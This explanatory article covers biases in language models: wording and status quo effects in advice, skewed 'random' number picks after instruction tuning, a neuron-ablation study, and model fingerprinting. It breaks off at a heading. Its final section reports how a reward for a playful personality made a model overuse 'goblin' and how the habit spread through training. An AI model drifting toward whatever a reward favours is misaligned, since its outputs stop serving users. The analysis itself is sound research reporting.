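When developers compare two models, they should calculate the difference in score separately for each wording. Suppose model X scores 72, 75 and 69% with three wordings and model Y scores 70, 73 and 67%. Each model's score varies by six points, but X leads by two points with every wording. If Y scored 75, 67 and 68% instead, X would have the same average lead but would lose with the first wording. A table of averages would be identical in both cases, so the benchmark's publishers need to report the score for every wording.

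## Framing: the same choice described as the status quo or as a change

Unlike a plain paraphrase, framing presents the same outcomes from a different perspective. For example, a question can give an operation's survival rate instead of its death rate, or ask whether to keep a bus lane instead of whether to introduce one. Status quo bias is a disproportionate preference for the current state of affairs. The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser demonstrated it in people in 1988, when their participants chose an option more often if the question described it as the status quo.

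In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Wynes, Shah and Milardović (2026) tested 11 language models for this bias. They put each of 7,548 queries to at least six models, which produced 54,888 responses. Some queries were requests for a recipe, a home heating system or a new car. Others concerned policies that cut emissions at the expense of animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality.

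### Existing and new policies

In the policy queries, each option was the status quo in one version of the question. DeWeerdt (2026) gives an example in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, an article in the magazine Anthropocene. One version asks whether to implement a new policy that would reduce emissions but harm a threatened species. The other asks whether to repeal an existing policy with the same two effects. A model whose answers depend only on the effects should either support the policy in both versions or oppose it in both.

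University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) found that the models it tested favoured existing plans over new ones. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, they answered "yes" 70% of the time if the plan already existed and 34% if it was new. The bias appeared whether the existing policy helped or hurt the climate, so a general leaning for or against climate action can't explain it.

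A habit of answering "no" is a more serious rival explanation. In DeWeerdt's example, "no" preserves the status quo in both versions, so a model that tended to say "no" would seem attached to existing policies. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models leaned towards "no" even after the researchers had reworded a question so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant before. This habit could not by itself produce the gap between 70% and 34%, because "yes" keeps an existing plan in one version and adopts a new one in the other, so a tendency to say "no" would lower both figures.

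### What "7.5 times more likely" means

DeWeerdt reports that, over 28,800 prompts, the models were on average 7.5 times "more likely" to advise keeping a current policy than changing it. But the University of Waterloo says the models reinforced existing decisions with "double the frequency". Both figures can be right if one is a ratio of odds and the other a ratio of probabilities.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With $p_1 = 0.70$ for existing plans and $p_0 = 0.34$ for new ones,

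$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} = \frac{0.70}{0.34} \approx 2.1, \qquad \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)} = \frac{2.33}{0.515} \approx 4.5$$

The models agreed about twice as often when the plan already existed, but the odds of agreement were 4.5 times as high. The two ratios are close when both probabilities are small. If agreement rose from 1% to 2%, the probability ratio would be 2 and the odds ratio 2.02.

A probability ratio of 7.5 is impossible for these plans, because 7.5 times 34% is 255%. The figure also doesn't fit another possible reading of DeWeerdt's wording, that the models recommended the status quo 7.5 times as often as a change. If half the plans were new, the models favoured the status quo in 70% of one half and 66% of the other, or 68% overall, which is about 2.1 times as often as a change.

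An odds ratio of 7.5 is consistent with overall figures that give 4.5. In this invented example, the models agree with one policy much more often than another, and making either policy the status quo multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.5.

| Policy | Agreement when new | Agreement when existing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less popular | 11.5% | 49.4% | 7.5 |
| More popular | 56.5% | 90.7% | 7.5 |
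| Both together | 34.0% | 70.0% | 4.5 |

Averaging over policies of different popularity shrinks the odds ratio, although the effect on each policy is the same. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no data, can estimate the effect within each policy as an odds ratio.

The factor of 7.5 is therefore most plausibly an odds ratio, but the published accounts of the study don't confirm this. A Russian report, *Учёные обнаружили у ИИ склонность держаться за статус-кво. Даже в климатических решениях* (2026), uses the word *shansy*, which means "odds" in statistics but also "chances" in everyday speech. It also gives the 70% and 34% for a single policy scenario, while the University of Waterloo gives them for policy plans in general. If they come from one scenario, 7.5 could be a probability ratio for the whole set of scenarios, but only if the models agreed with new policies at most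 13% of the time. The 70% and 34% are easier to interpret than any ratio because they show how often the advice differed.

### When a preference for the status quo is reasonable

If two bus companies offer a town equally good contracts and switching between them costs €50,000, a sensible adviser would recommend keeping whichever contract the town already has. An experiment that swapped which contract was in place would show a preference for the status quo both times, even though the adviser had made no mistake.

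Wynes and colleagues presented each option in turn as the status quo, which therefore rules out the merits of the options as an explanation but not the cost of changing. People may also have invested money expecting an existing policy to continue, and its effects are known, while those of a new policy are a forecast. Neither version of DeWeerdt's example mentions such costs, so it might be reasonable for a model's answer to allow for them. Some of the gap between 70% and 34% could be defensible caution, and the swap alone can't show how much.

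Another test could separate caution from a response to the label. The experimenter would state in both versions that adopting or abandoning the policy costs nothing and that its effects are equally certain either way. Any remaining gap between the model's answers would be an error. The experimenter could then add a switching cost and gradually raise it. A cautious model should become more reluctant to switch as the cost rises, while the answers of a model that responds only to the words "new" and "existing" should hardly change.

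*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) offers a partial version of this test. It adapts a budget task from Samuelson and Zeckhauser, in which the chooser divides money between highways and car safety. Each of 24 simulated people made the choice four times, with a different one of the four possible allocations as the status quo each time. All the models showed considerable status quo bias, though GPT-4o showed less. The analysis also recorded how far each option was from the status quo, which helps separate two explanations for the bias. Caution about large changes should make an option less attractive the further it is from the status quo, while a response to the label should help only the status quo itself.

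The consumer results are harder to call errors. Models were four times more likely to recommend an electric car to users who said they had owned one before. That history is relevant because previous owners may already have a charger at home and know whether they like driving the car. DeWeerdt raises the possibility that the models were also flattering users' apparent tastes. The models recommended electric cars more often to users from places where such cars are common, which may reflect better charging networks. But in almost every region, they still recommended electric cars less often than people there bought them. Wynes and colleagues suggest that old training data could be the reason, which would be a flaw rather than defensible caution.

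The bias also varied by subject. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports no clear bias in the advice on recipes and home heating. Of the suggested recipes, 36% were vegetarian and 4% vegan, and heat pumps made up 21% of the heating recommendations. To show status quo bias, these shares would have to be compared with shares from cases where only the user's current situation differs.

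### How closely models resemble people

People show much the same effect as the models did with policies. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) describes an Irish experiment in which a large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Participants who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than those who read that it was already in place. This difference was larger than the one between cyclists and non-cyclists, or between regular drivers and other people. Models could have picked up the bias from the human-written text they learn from, but a similar result doesn't prove that the cause is the same.

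According to PsyPost, language models giving moral advice were more likely than human participants to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might have helped more people. Either status quo bias, a preference for the current state, or omission bias, a preference for inaction, can produce this result. The two usually favour the same choice, but not when the current state will end unless someone acts. If a policy expires next month, for example, keeping it requires a vote to renew it. A 1994 paper by Maurice Schweitzer, which *CogBias* (2026) cites, set out to separate the two effects in people. Questions about expiring policies would do the same for language models.

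For other biases, how closely models resemble people depends on the kind of question. In *AI is only human*, Klement describes tests by Bini and colleagues (2026) of six biases in preferences and seven questions about beliefs. The preference tasks included loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losing a sum more than one enjoys gaining it. GPT, Claude and Gemini often answered these tasks as people do. The belief questions included anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. For instance, people who have just considered whether a river is longer than 5,000 km tend to guess a greater length than people asked about 500 km. Most models gave the rational answer to the belief questions almost every time. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with more rational preferences and more human-like beliefs.

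Klement's explanation is that belief questions are usually mathematical, and models do mathematics well, while for preferences they have only human writing to draw on. That doesn't explain Llama's results. Famous test questions also appear in textbooks with their answers, so a model could give the rational answer from memory, and an irrelevant number could still influence it in a real negotiation.

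Results on positive and negative framing are similarly mixed. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) gave three models a well-known problem about two treatment programmes for a disease. All three chose one programme when the outcomes were described as people saved, and the other when equivalent outcomes were described as deaths. When the researchers repeated the test in August 2023 with an updated version of Google's Bard, it chose consistently. One consistent pair of answers to a famous problem is weak evidence that the update removed the bias. Ermakova, Firsov and Kamps (2026), in *Biais de confirmation, de cadrage et de position dans les LLMs*, still found that positive or negative wording changed the conclusions of open models from five families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama.

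GPT-4o showed less status quo bias than the other models on the budget task, but DeWeerdt reports that the bias on climate policy persists in the most recent models. It is less clear whether reasoning helps. It should help with anchoring and other questions that have a calculable answer, but on a policy trade-off, a longer reasoning text could either expose the effect of the frame or just supply more arguments for the existing policy. Running the same model with and without its thinking mode on the Waterloo queries would test this directly.

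Some research uses human-like bias deliberately. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) had GPT-4, GPT-5 and open models predict the choices of 1,648 people, who showed framing and status quo effects. Predicting a biased choice correctly is a success in this task, but it doesn't mean the model would recommend that choice to a user who wanted advice.

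### Asking in both frames, naming alternatives and ignoring the frame

Asking in both frames works like the swap test for job candidates. The user asks once with the policy already in place and once with it as a proposal. If the model supports the policy both times, the frame did not determine the answer. If its answer changes, the average log-odds of agreement give an estimate of its view without the frame. For the Waterloo figures, the log-odds are 0.85 for existing plans and −0.66 for new ones:

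$$\frac{0.85 + (-0.66)}{2} \approx 0.09$$

This corresponds to agreement of about 52%, so without the frame the models would have been almost evenly divided on these plans.

Averaging the answers to the two prompts removes any allowance for real switching costs along with the bias. This isn't a problem with résumés, because their order is arbitrary. But a town either has a bus lane or it doesn't, so one of the two prompts is false. It is therefore better to use the two frames to detect a problem. When the answers differ, the user can ask what the change would cost, check the figures, and then put them in the prompt. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) also switches which of two options is the status quo, but has the model answer on a seven-point scale, which can reveal a shift from strong to weak support that a yes-or-no answer would hide.

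Naming the alternatives helps most with open requests. A user who asks for "a heating system" may never hear about heat pumps, and naming them in the request at least makes the model consider them. Naming alternatives is less promising for policy questions, because the Waterloo queries already described the change under discussion and the models still favoured the existing policy. The order in which alternatives are listed can also affect the choice.

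Telling the model to ignore the frame is easy, but similar instructions about the order of options have failed, and one made GPT-3.5-turbo's bias slightly worse. The instruction could also lead the model to ignore genuine switching costs. A more precise prompt would ask the model to list the costs of switching and of staying, judge the two outcomes as if neither were in place, and only then subtract the cost of switching.

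Wynes advises users to ask models to argue for doing something new. He offers this as an untested suggestion, and it could replace one bias with another. Ermakova and colleagues found that models tend to reinforce the premises in a user's question, so a model asked only for reasons to change may produce a convincing list even when the user should keep things as they are. Asking for the strongest case on each side avoids favouring either, though the user then has to weigh the two.

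## Random numbers: the preference for 7, 17 and 42

When someone asks for a random number, every number in the range should be equally likely. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for several kinds of random choice, 200 times each at temperature 1. From 1 to 10, the model chose 7 in 97% of calls. From 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78%. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model always complied but chose 37 in 52% of calls. It also gave heads in 85% of coin flips and G for 47% of random letters.

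The total variation distance from an even spread is the sum of the amounts by which numbers exceed their fair share. For picks from 1 to 10, the fair share is 0.10, so 7, with a share of 0.97, exceeds it by 0.87. The other nine numbers have 0.03 between them, so none of them can exceed 0.10, and the distance is 0.87. A model that always gave the same number would have a distance of 0.90.

Asked 200 times for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave only 15 different numbers. A fair generator should give about 87, because each number has a probability of $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, of never coming up. Most of the other models that Jang and colleagues tested also had a strong favourite.

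| Model | Favourite from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Different numbers in 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

GPT-5.4 came much closer to a fair generator than the others, though it still chose 73 eleven times as often as it should have.

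### Computing the probability of every number

Sampling can reveal a favourite this strong, but it is not good enough to measure small preferences. In 100 draws from 1 to 100, a fair generator misses about 37 numbers. Only these fall short of their fair share, each by 0.01, so the generator would seem to be 0.37 away from an even spread. The typical base model in Ansari's study was actually only 0.24 away at this range.

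Ansari therefore computed the probability of each integer $n$ directly:

$$P(n) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}(n)} \Big[\prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{prompt}, v_{<i})\Big] \times P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(n)$ is the set of spellings of $n$, and each spelling $v$ consists of tokens $v_1, v_2$ and so on. The product is the probability that the model writes those tokens in order, and the last factor is the probability that it then stops.

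The stop probability matters because 1 is also the beginning of 17. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit, starting with 1 with probability 0.80 and then adding a 7 with probability 0.60. Without the stop probability, 1 gets 0.80 and 17 gets 0.48. These add up to 1.28, which is more than 1 because every 17 has also been counted as a 1. If the model stops after a lone 1 with probability 0.01 and after 17 with probability 0.99, the correct figures are 0.008 for 1 and 0.475 for 17.

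The sum over spellings includes each number with and without a space before it. A number that continues a line usually has the space, while one that opens a chat reply usually doesn't. Scoring only one spelling could miss most of a model's answers, and the figures would still look plausible.

Adding up $P(n)$ over the whole range gives the probability that the model answers with a bare number. Ansari divided each $P(n)$ by this total to get the distribution over numbers, and left out models for which the total was below 10%. Without that rule, the base version of Mistral-7B would have had the most even distribution in the study, even though its total was only 2.7%.

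The method has small gaps. It leaves out unusual spellings, such as 17 written as 1 followed by 7 in a model that has a single token for 17. Ansari checked it against real samples for only one model, Qwen3-0.6B. Of 5,000 sampled replies, 14.4% were bare numbers, close to the computed 15.0%. The most common number made up 58.7% of these, compared with a computed 57.9%.

### What instruction tuning changes

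Ansari compared 15 base models of up to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. He gave the base models two answered examples before the request and started the tuned models' replies with "Answer: ", so that a number would come next in both cases. The table shows eight of the pairs for the range 1 to 30. An even spread would give each number 3.3%, and the largest possible distance from it is 0.967.

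| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned | Probability of 17, base | Probability of 17, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 | 3.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 | 6.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 | 14 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
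| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 | 3.8% | 19.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 | 5.7% | 7.0% |

The distribution became less even after tuning in all 15 pairs, but the tuned models did not converge on one number. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, a split that chance would often produce. Software settings don't explain the concentration, since discarding the least likely tokens, as many services do, typically added only 0.035 to the distance.

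Ansari tested the tuned models with and without the "Answer: " opening, which gave 33 usable sets of results. For the range 1 to 10, the number 7 was the favourite in 28 of the 33 sets, but it was already the favourite in 11 of 16 base models. Agreement was much weaker for larger ranges. The most common favourite was 14 for 1 to 20 (12 of 33 sets), 17 for 1 to 30 (14 of 33) and 42 for 1 to 100 (13 of 33).

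The tuned models were more alike in the numbers they avoided. When picking from 1 to 100, the typical base model chose multiples of 10 about 92% as often as a uniform random draw would, while the typical tuned model almost never chose them. Base models chose the two ends of the range at 30 to 60% of the rate for an average number in between, and tuned models chose them at less than 0.1% of that rate.

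These drops partly result from the concentration of picks. Suppose a model choosing from 1 to 30 picks 17 with probability 98% and the other 29 numbers with equal probability. It picks 1 as often as any number except 17, yet the probability of 1 is only about 2% of the average for 2 through 29, because that average includes 17. The measured figures for the ends are much lower than 2%, so the avoidance is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it.

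The other multiples of 5 are a fairer comparison for round numbers because the two sets are about the same size. From 1 to 100 there are ten of them and nine multiples of 10, excluding 100 as an endpoint. Concentration on a few favourites should affect both sets equally, but the tuned models still gave the other multiples of 5 about 16% of their fair share, so they seem to avoid round numbers in particular. DeepSeek-V3.2's preference for 1 shows that not all tuned models avoid the ends of the range.

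Tuned models also favoured odd numbers, but the evidence is consistent only for the range 1 to 100. Ansari excluded the ends of the range, the multiples of 5 and each model's favourite number to rule them out as causes. The typical tuned model then gave odd numbers about twice the probability of even ones, and 27 of the 33 sets of results showed a preference for odd numbers.

### Isolating the effect of tuning

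Ansari's base and tuned models had different prompts, which could account for some of the difference. Jang and colleagues removed this problem by changing the weights gradually and keeping the prompt fixed. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ are the weights before and after tuning, they ran the model with

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

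The five tasks included a fair coin flip, a choice from 1 to 5 with equal probabilities and a choice with stated probabilities of 70% and 30%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance from the requested distribution was 0.198 with none of the change in weights from tuning ($\alpha = 0$), 0.291 with half of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 1.25 times the change. This is strong evidence that the change in weights causes the model's answers to concentrate on certain options.

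More training doesn't necessarily have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, but without instruction tuning, did slightly better at these tasks than the base model. In OLMo-2, whose developers released the model after every stage, the distance grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferred answers and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

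Rewarding answers one at a time can produce such a loss of diversity. If a model gives answer $n$ with probability $p_n$ and each answer gets a reward $r_n$, the expected reward is $\sum_n p_n r_n$. If 7 gets 0.51 and 4 gets 0.50, alternating between them averages 0.505, while always answering 7 averages 0.51. Even a tiny difference in reward therefore makes it best to always give the same answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B's average distance still rose from 0.20 to 0.45, although its developers describe its tuning as training on example answers without reinforcement learning.

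### The human preference for 7

People also favour 7. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, whose results Ansari cites, asked 558 passersby for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. When they combined these answers with those from three earlier studies, 28.4% of the 1,770 people had chosen 7, compared with the 10% expected if every digit were equally likely.

Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous. The numbers 0 and 1 are too close to the end, 5 is a traditional midpoint, and the even numbers and multiples of 3 belong to familiar groups, which leaves only 7. The tuned models partly fit this account, since they avoid the ends and sometimes favour odd numbers. But they hardly avoid midpoints, and the theory does not explain why they avoid round numbers.

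The size of the preference differs even more. GPT-4o chose 7 in 97% of its answers, while people in these studies chose it about 28% of the time. So GPT-4o repeats the most common human answer rather than reproducing the variety in people's answers. The comparison is inexact because the passersby gave the first number that came to mind, not a random one.

The models could have picked up human habits from their training data. Consistent with this, base models, which are trained on human text, already favour 7 when choosing a number from 1 to 10. Ansari couldn't test whether the tuning data strengthened the preference, because he didn't have access to it.

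### Switching off one neuron

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, looked for the preference inside Qwen3-4B. Here, a neuron is a single number $z$ that a layer computes. The model multiplies it by a fixed list of weights $v$ and adds the result, $zv$, to its activations for the current token. Setting $z$ to zero removes the neuron's contribution and leaves the rest of the network in place.

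Huang and Liu compared prompts for 1 to 30 with prompts for other ranges and recorded how each neuron's value just before the answer changed. They gave each neuron two scores. The first was the change multiplied by the neuron's direct effect on the first digit. The second was the change multiplied by the gradient of the log-odds between 17 and the rival answer, which estimates the effect on the complete number. They pooled the 20 highest-scoring neurons on each measure from the last quarter of the layers, then kept the top 20 overall.

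Next they set each candidate neuron to zero. They kept only neurons whose removal left the usual answers for 1 to 10, 1 to 30 and 1 to 100 unchanged. From these they chose the one that raised the probability of 17 most on the 1 to 40 prompt. Earlier experiments had pointed to this neuron.

A large effect on the original 1 to 40 prompts was therefore guaranteed. For a fairer test, they wrote 20 new wordings of the request, 16 of which were usable for Qwen3-4B, and sampled 32 replies to each. Zeroing the neuron raised the share of replies that gave 17 from 0.02 to 0.77. Zeroing the neurons they had selected in two related models raised it from 0.00 to 0.69 in one and from 0.15 to 0.95 in the other.

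As a control, Huang and Liu zeroed 100 random neurons whose output weights $v$ had the same overall size. None of these changes raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003. But zeroing a neuron removes its contribution $zv$, which is almost nothing if its value $z$ is near zero, even when its weights are large. The control therefore shows that the effect is unusual, but it doesn't rule out that removing other contributions of the same size would have a similar effect.

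On a prompt for a number from 1 to 20, zeroing the neuron also changed an answer from 13 to 5, so the neuron isn't specific to this one choice. None of the three models passed all the checks that Huang and Liu set in advance. On 571 arithmetic problems, zeroing the neuron changed the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.01 on average, but by 0.62 in the worst case.

These results show that the neuron influences the choice, but not where the preference came from. Zeroing it on the 1 to 40 prompt made 17 more common, so the neuron normally makes 17 less likely there. The tendency towards 17 must come from the rest of the network, since it remains when the neuron is off. On one prompt for 1 to 30, moving its value partway towards zero had the opposite effect, changing the answer from 17 to 15. The neuron's role therefore depends on the prompt, and it would be wrong to call it a "17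 neuron".

The neuron's effect is also mostly indirect. In two examples where zeroing it changed the answer from 23 to 17, its own contribution accounted for about 7% of the shift in the first digit from 2 to 1, while changes in neurons in the last four layers accounted for about 87%.

The neuron also accounts for little of the natural variation between prompts. When Huang and Liu copied its value from a request for equal probabilities into an ordinary request, or the other way round, the answers moved only about 1% of the way towards those of the other prompt. Huang and Liu studied only finished models and leave open where the preference comes from. Finding out would require following it through training, for example by testing the same neuron in the base model and after each stage of tuning.

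### Simulated people, ties and fingerprints

The loss of diversity matters most when someone uses repeated answers to represent a population. Some researchers simulate surveys by giving a model a few details about a person, such as age, sex, education and party, followed by a survey question. They repeat this for many invented people and treat the answers as a sample.

Jang and colleagues tested this method on 100 questions from American opinion surveys. In a smaller test, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 of 100 combinations of person and question. Many real people who fit the same six-attribute description would disagree, and the simulated survey loses that variation. The average distance from the real survey results was 0.46. Using descriptions of the actual respondents didn't help, as the distance was then 0.48. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o once for the percentage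 who would choose each answer, the distance fell to 0.22.

The result is similar when a model has to break a tie. If GPT-4o drew the winner of a 100-ticket raffle, ticket 42 would win 78% of the time, and most tickets would almost never win. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues asked seven models to choose randomly among equivalent options, such as symbols, directions or synonymous instructions (*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). They measured randomness as the entropy of the choices divided by its maximum, which is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 1 if it picks every option equally often.

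On the English text tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.11, about what a model would score by picking the same one of four options 97% of the time. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78 in English but only 0.18 in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, so the results may not apply when it is on.

A stable preference can also help identify a model, for example when a company wants to check that a service isn't secretly running a cheaper model than the one it pays for. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models for 294 integers between 1 and 355 in a single reply. They trained a classifier on 3,525 of these sequences, using how often numbers appeared and the order they came in. It identified the right model 92.7% of the time from one new sequence and 97.1% of the time from four. Always guessing the most common model in the collection would be right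 about 13% of the time.

The classifier relied mostly on the overall statistics of the sequence. Removing the part that used them lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, while removing the part that tracked how each number related to earlier ones lowered it by 1.5. The correct model was always among the 51 candidates, so the result doesn't show how well the method would recognise a model outside that set. A dishonest provider could also defeat the method by sending requests for numbers to an ordinary random generator.

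### External generators, prompts and training

An external generator is the best remedy for a plain random choice. The software draws the number and passes it to the model, so the model has no influence on the result. Ansari recommends this for closed models. For models with visible probabilities, he suggests limiting the choice to valid numbers, rescaling their probabilities to add up to one and drawing from those. This removes invalid answers but not the bias, because the distribution is the same uneven one he measured, in which Gemma 3 4B chooses 17 almost every time.

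A random number generator can also make uneven choices if it has the probabilities. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was good at writing down the distribution described in a prompt. When software drew from the distribution GPT-4o had written, the average distance from the target distribution was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when the model made each choice itself.

Prompts that left the choice to GPT-4o did little to reduce its bias. Jang and colleagues told it about the bias, gave it 20 examples with the right proportions and had it reason step by step, but the average distance never fell below 0.43. One prompt described a correct algorithm for choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time: pick a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, then answer A if $u$ is below 0.7 and B otherwise. The model followed the rule every time, but it had to make up $u$ itself, and its values ranged only from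 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A.

Asking for a list of 20 choices in one reply produced much more accurate proportions, with an average distance of 0.03. But the lists were almost identical from one call to the next, so a user who takes the first item each time still gets a predictable answer.

Raising the temperature can't fix a preference this strong. On the same 70/30 request, A led B by 14.75 in log-odds, while the correct lead is 0.85. Sampling divides the log-odds by the temperature, so a correct split would need a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's limit is 2, and at 2 the model would still answer A more than 99.9% of the time.

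Changing the prompt between calls helps when each simulated person has to give a separate answer. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the place of the personal description, which reduced the distance between the simulated and real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. This method uses the model's sensitivity to order and wording to spread out the answers. Changing only the spacing and punctuation had no such effect. The simulated differences between Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variation wasn't just noise. But asking directly for the percentages was more accurate when only the overall result mattered.

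Training for diversity would address the cause, but Jang and colleagues only propose it. They suggest rewarding a group of answers for matching the requested distribution, instead of scoring each answer alone, and testing models with repeated requests, since a single answer of 7 looks acceptable. GPT-5.4 gives its favourite number 11% of the time, so a tuned model's answers need not be as concentrated as GPT-4o's, but the comparison doesn't show which part of GPT-5.4's training made the difference.

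## Goblins in ChatGPT: how a reward spread a verbal habit

Unlike a random number, a word in a metaphor has no correct frequency. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a verbal habit that staff found by comparing versions of ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked colleagues to add both words to the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

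A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common, but that could mean going from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses or from 4 to 11 per hundred. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so outsiders can't tell how often users saw the word "goblin". The company wasn't especially worried at the time, but it looked again after GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed a larger increase.

### The Nerdy personality

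ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions to the prompt. One of them, Nerdy, told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response was

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

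Some of this factor of 78 may come from the users, since people who want a nerdy assistant may ask more often about fantasy games, where goblins are relevant. The prompt also encouraged whimsical language, regardless of what the model had learned in training. OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. That is weak evidence by itself, because a fashionable word could also appear mainly where the prompt asks for playfulness.

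### The reward

The comparison of outputs from reinforcement learning (training with rewards) is better evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not answers, and it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. If the creature words didn't affect the reward, scores should be higher with them in about half of the datasets. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with scores higher for the creature words in 16 of them. Chance alone would split 21 datasets at least that unevenly about 2.7% of the time, and the same share would be even less likely with more datasets.

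But the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Comparing answers to the same task doesn't control for those differences, so the reward may have favoured a style in which goblins are common. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same answers and scoring them again. Training would have made goblins more common whether the reward favoured the word or the style.

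As with random numbers, even a tiny difference in reward can have a strong effect. OpenAI doesn't name its training method, but GRPO, the method described earlier for multiple-choice questions, shows how. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two with a goblin score 0.71 while the other six score 0.70. The mean is 0.7025 and the standard deviation is 0.0043. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the goblin answers an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. A bonus ten times as large would give the same advantages. In real training, the scores would also differ for other reasons, which would increase the standard deviation and weaken the effect.

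### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the mentions came from other responses. To find out whether the habit was spreading to those responses, OpenAI tracked both words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

One would expect this if training raised the score of "goblin" by the same amount regardless of the prompt. Suppose that 1% of responses mention goblins with the Nerdy prompt and 0.01% without it. Adding 1.1 to the log-odds in both cases roughly triples the rates, to about 3% and 0.03%. Both conditions use the same weights, and the reward doesn't penalise goblins in ordinary responses.

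Another reward or dataset in the same training could have caused both rises, so the parallel increase doesn't prove that the Nerdy reward did. Training the model again without the Nerdy reward would separate these explanations. OpenAI reports no such run and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

The second route is the reuse of model outputs. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI describes a feedback loop: the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, the model mentions goblins more often, and these answers become training examples that make goblins more likely still.

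Training a new model on an older model's answers wouldn't by itself make the word "goblin" more common. If 1% of the older model's answers mention goblins and the new model learns from a random sample of them, about 1% of its examples will mention goblins too. The rate rises only if something favours the word, such as a reward or a preference for high-scoring answers when developers choose the examples. If the reward doubled the rate in each of three rounds and each new model kept the earlier gains, the final rate would be eight times the original.

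OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search doesn't show how many of the examples came from earlier models or how much they contributed to the habit.

Independent experiments support the idea that style spreads this way. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and another on answers by Gemma-2-9B. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. But after Llama and Gemma base models both learned from the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

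### Four corrections

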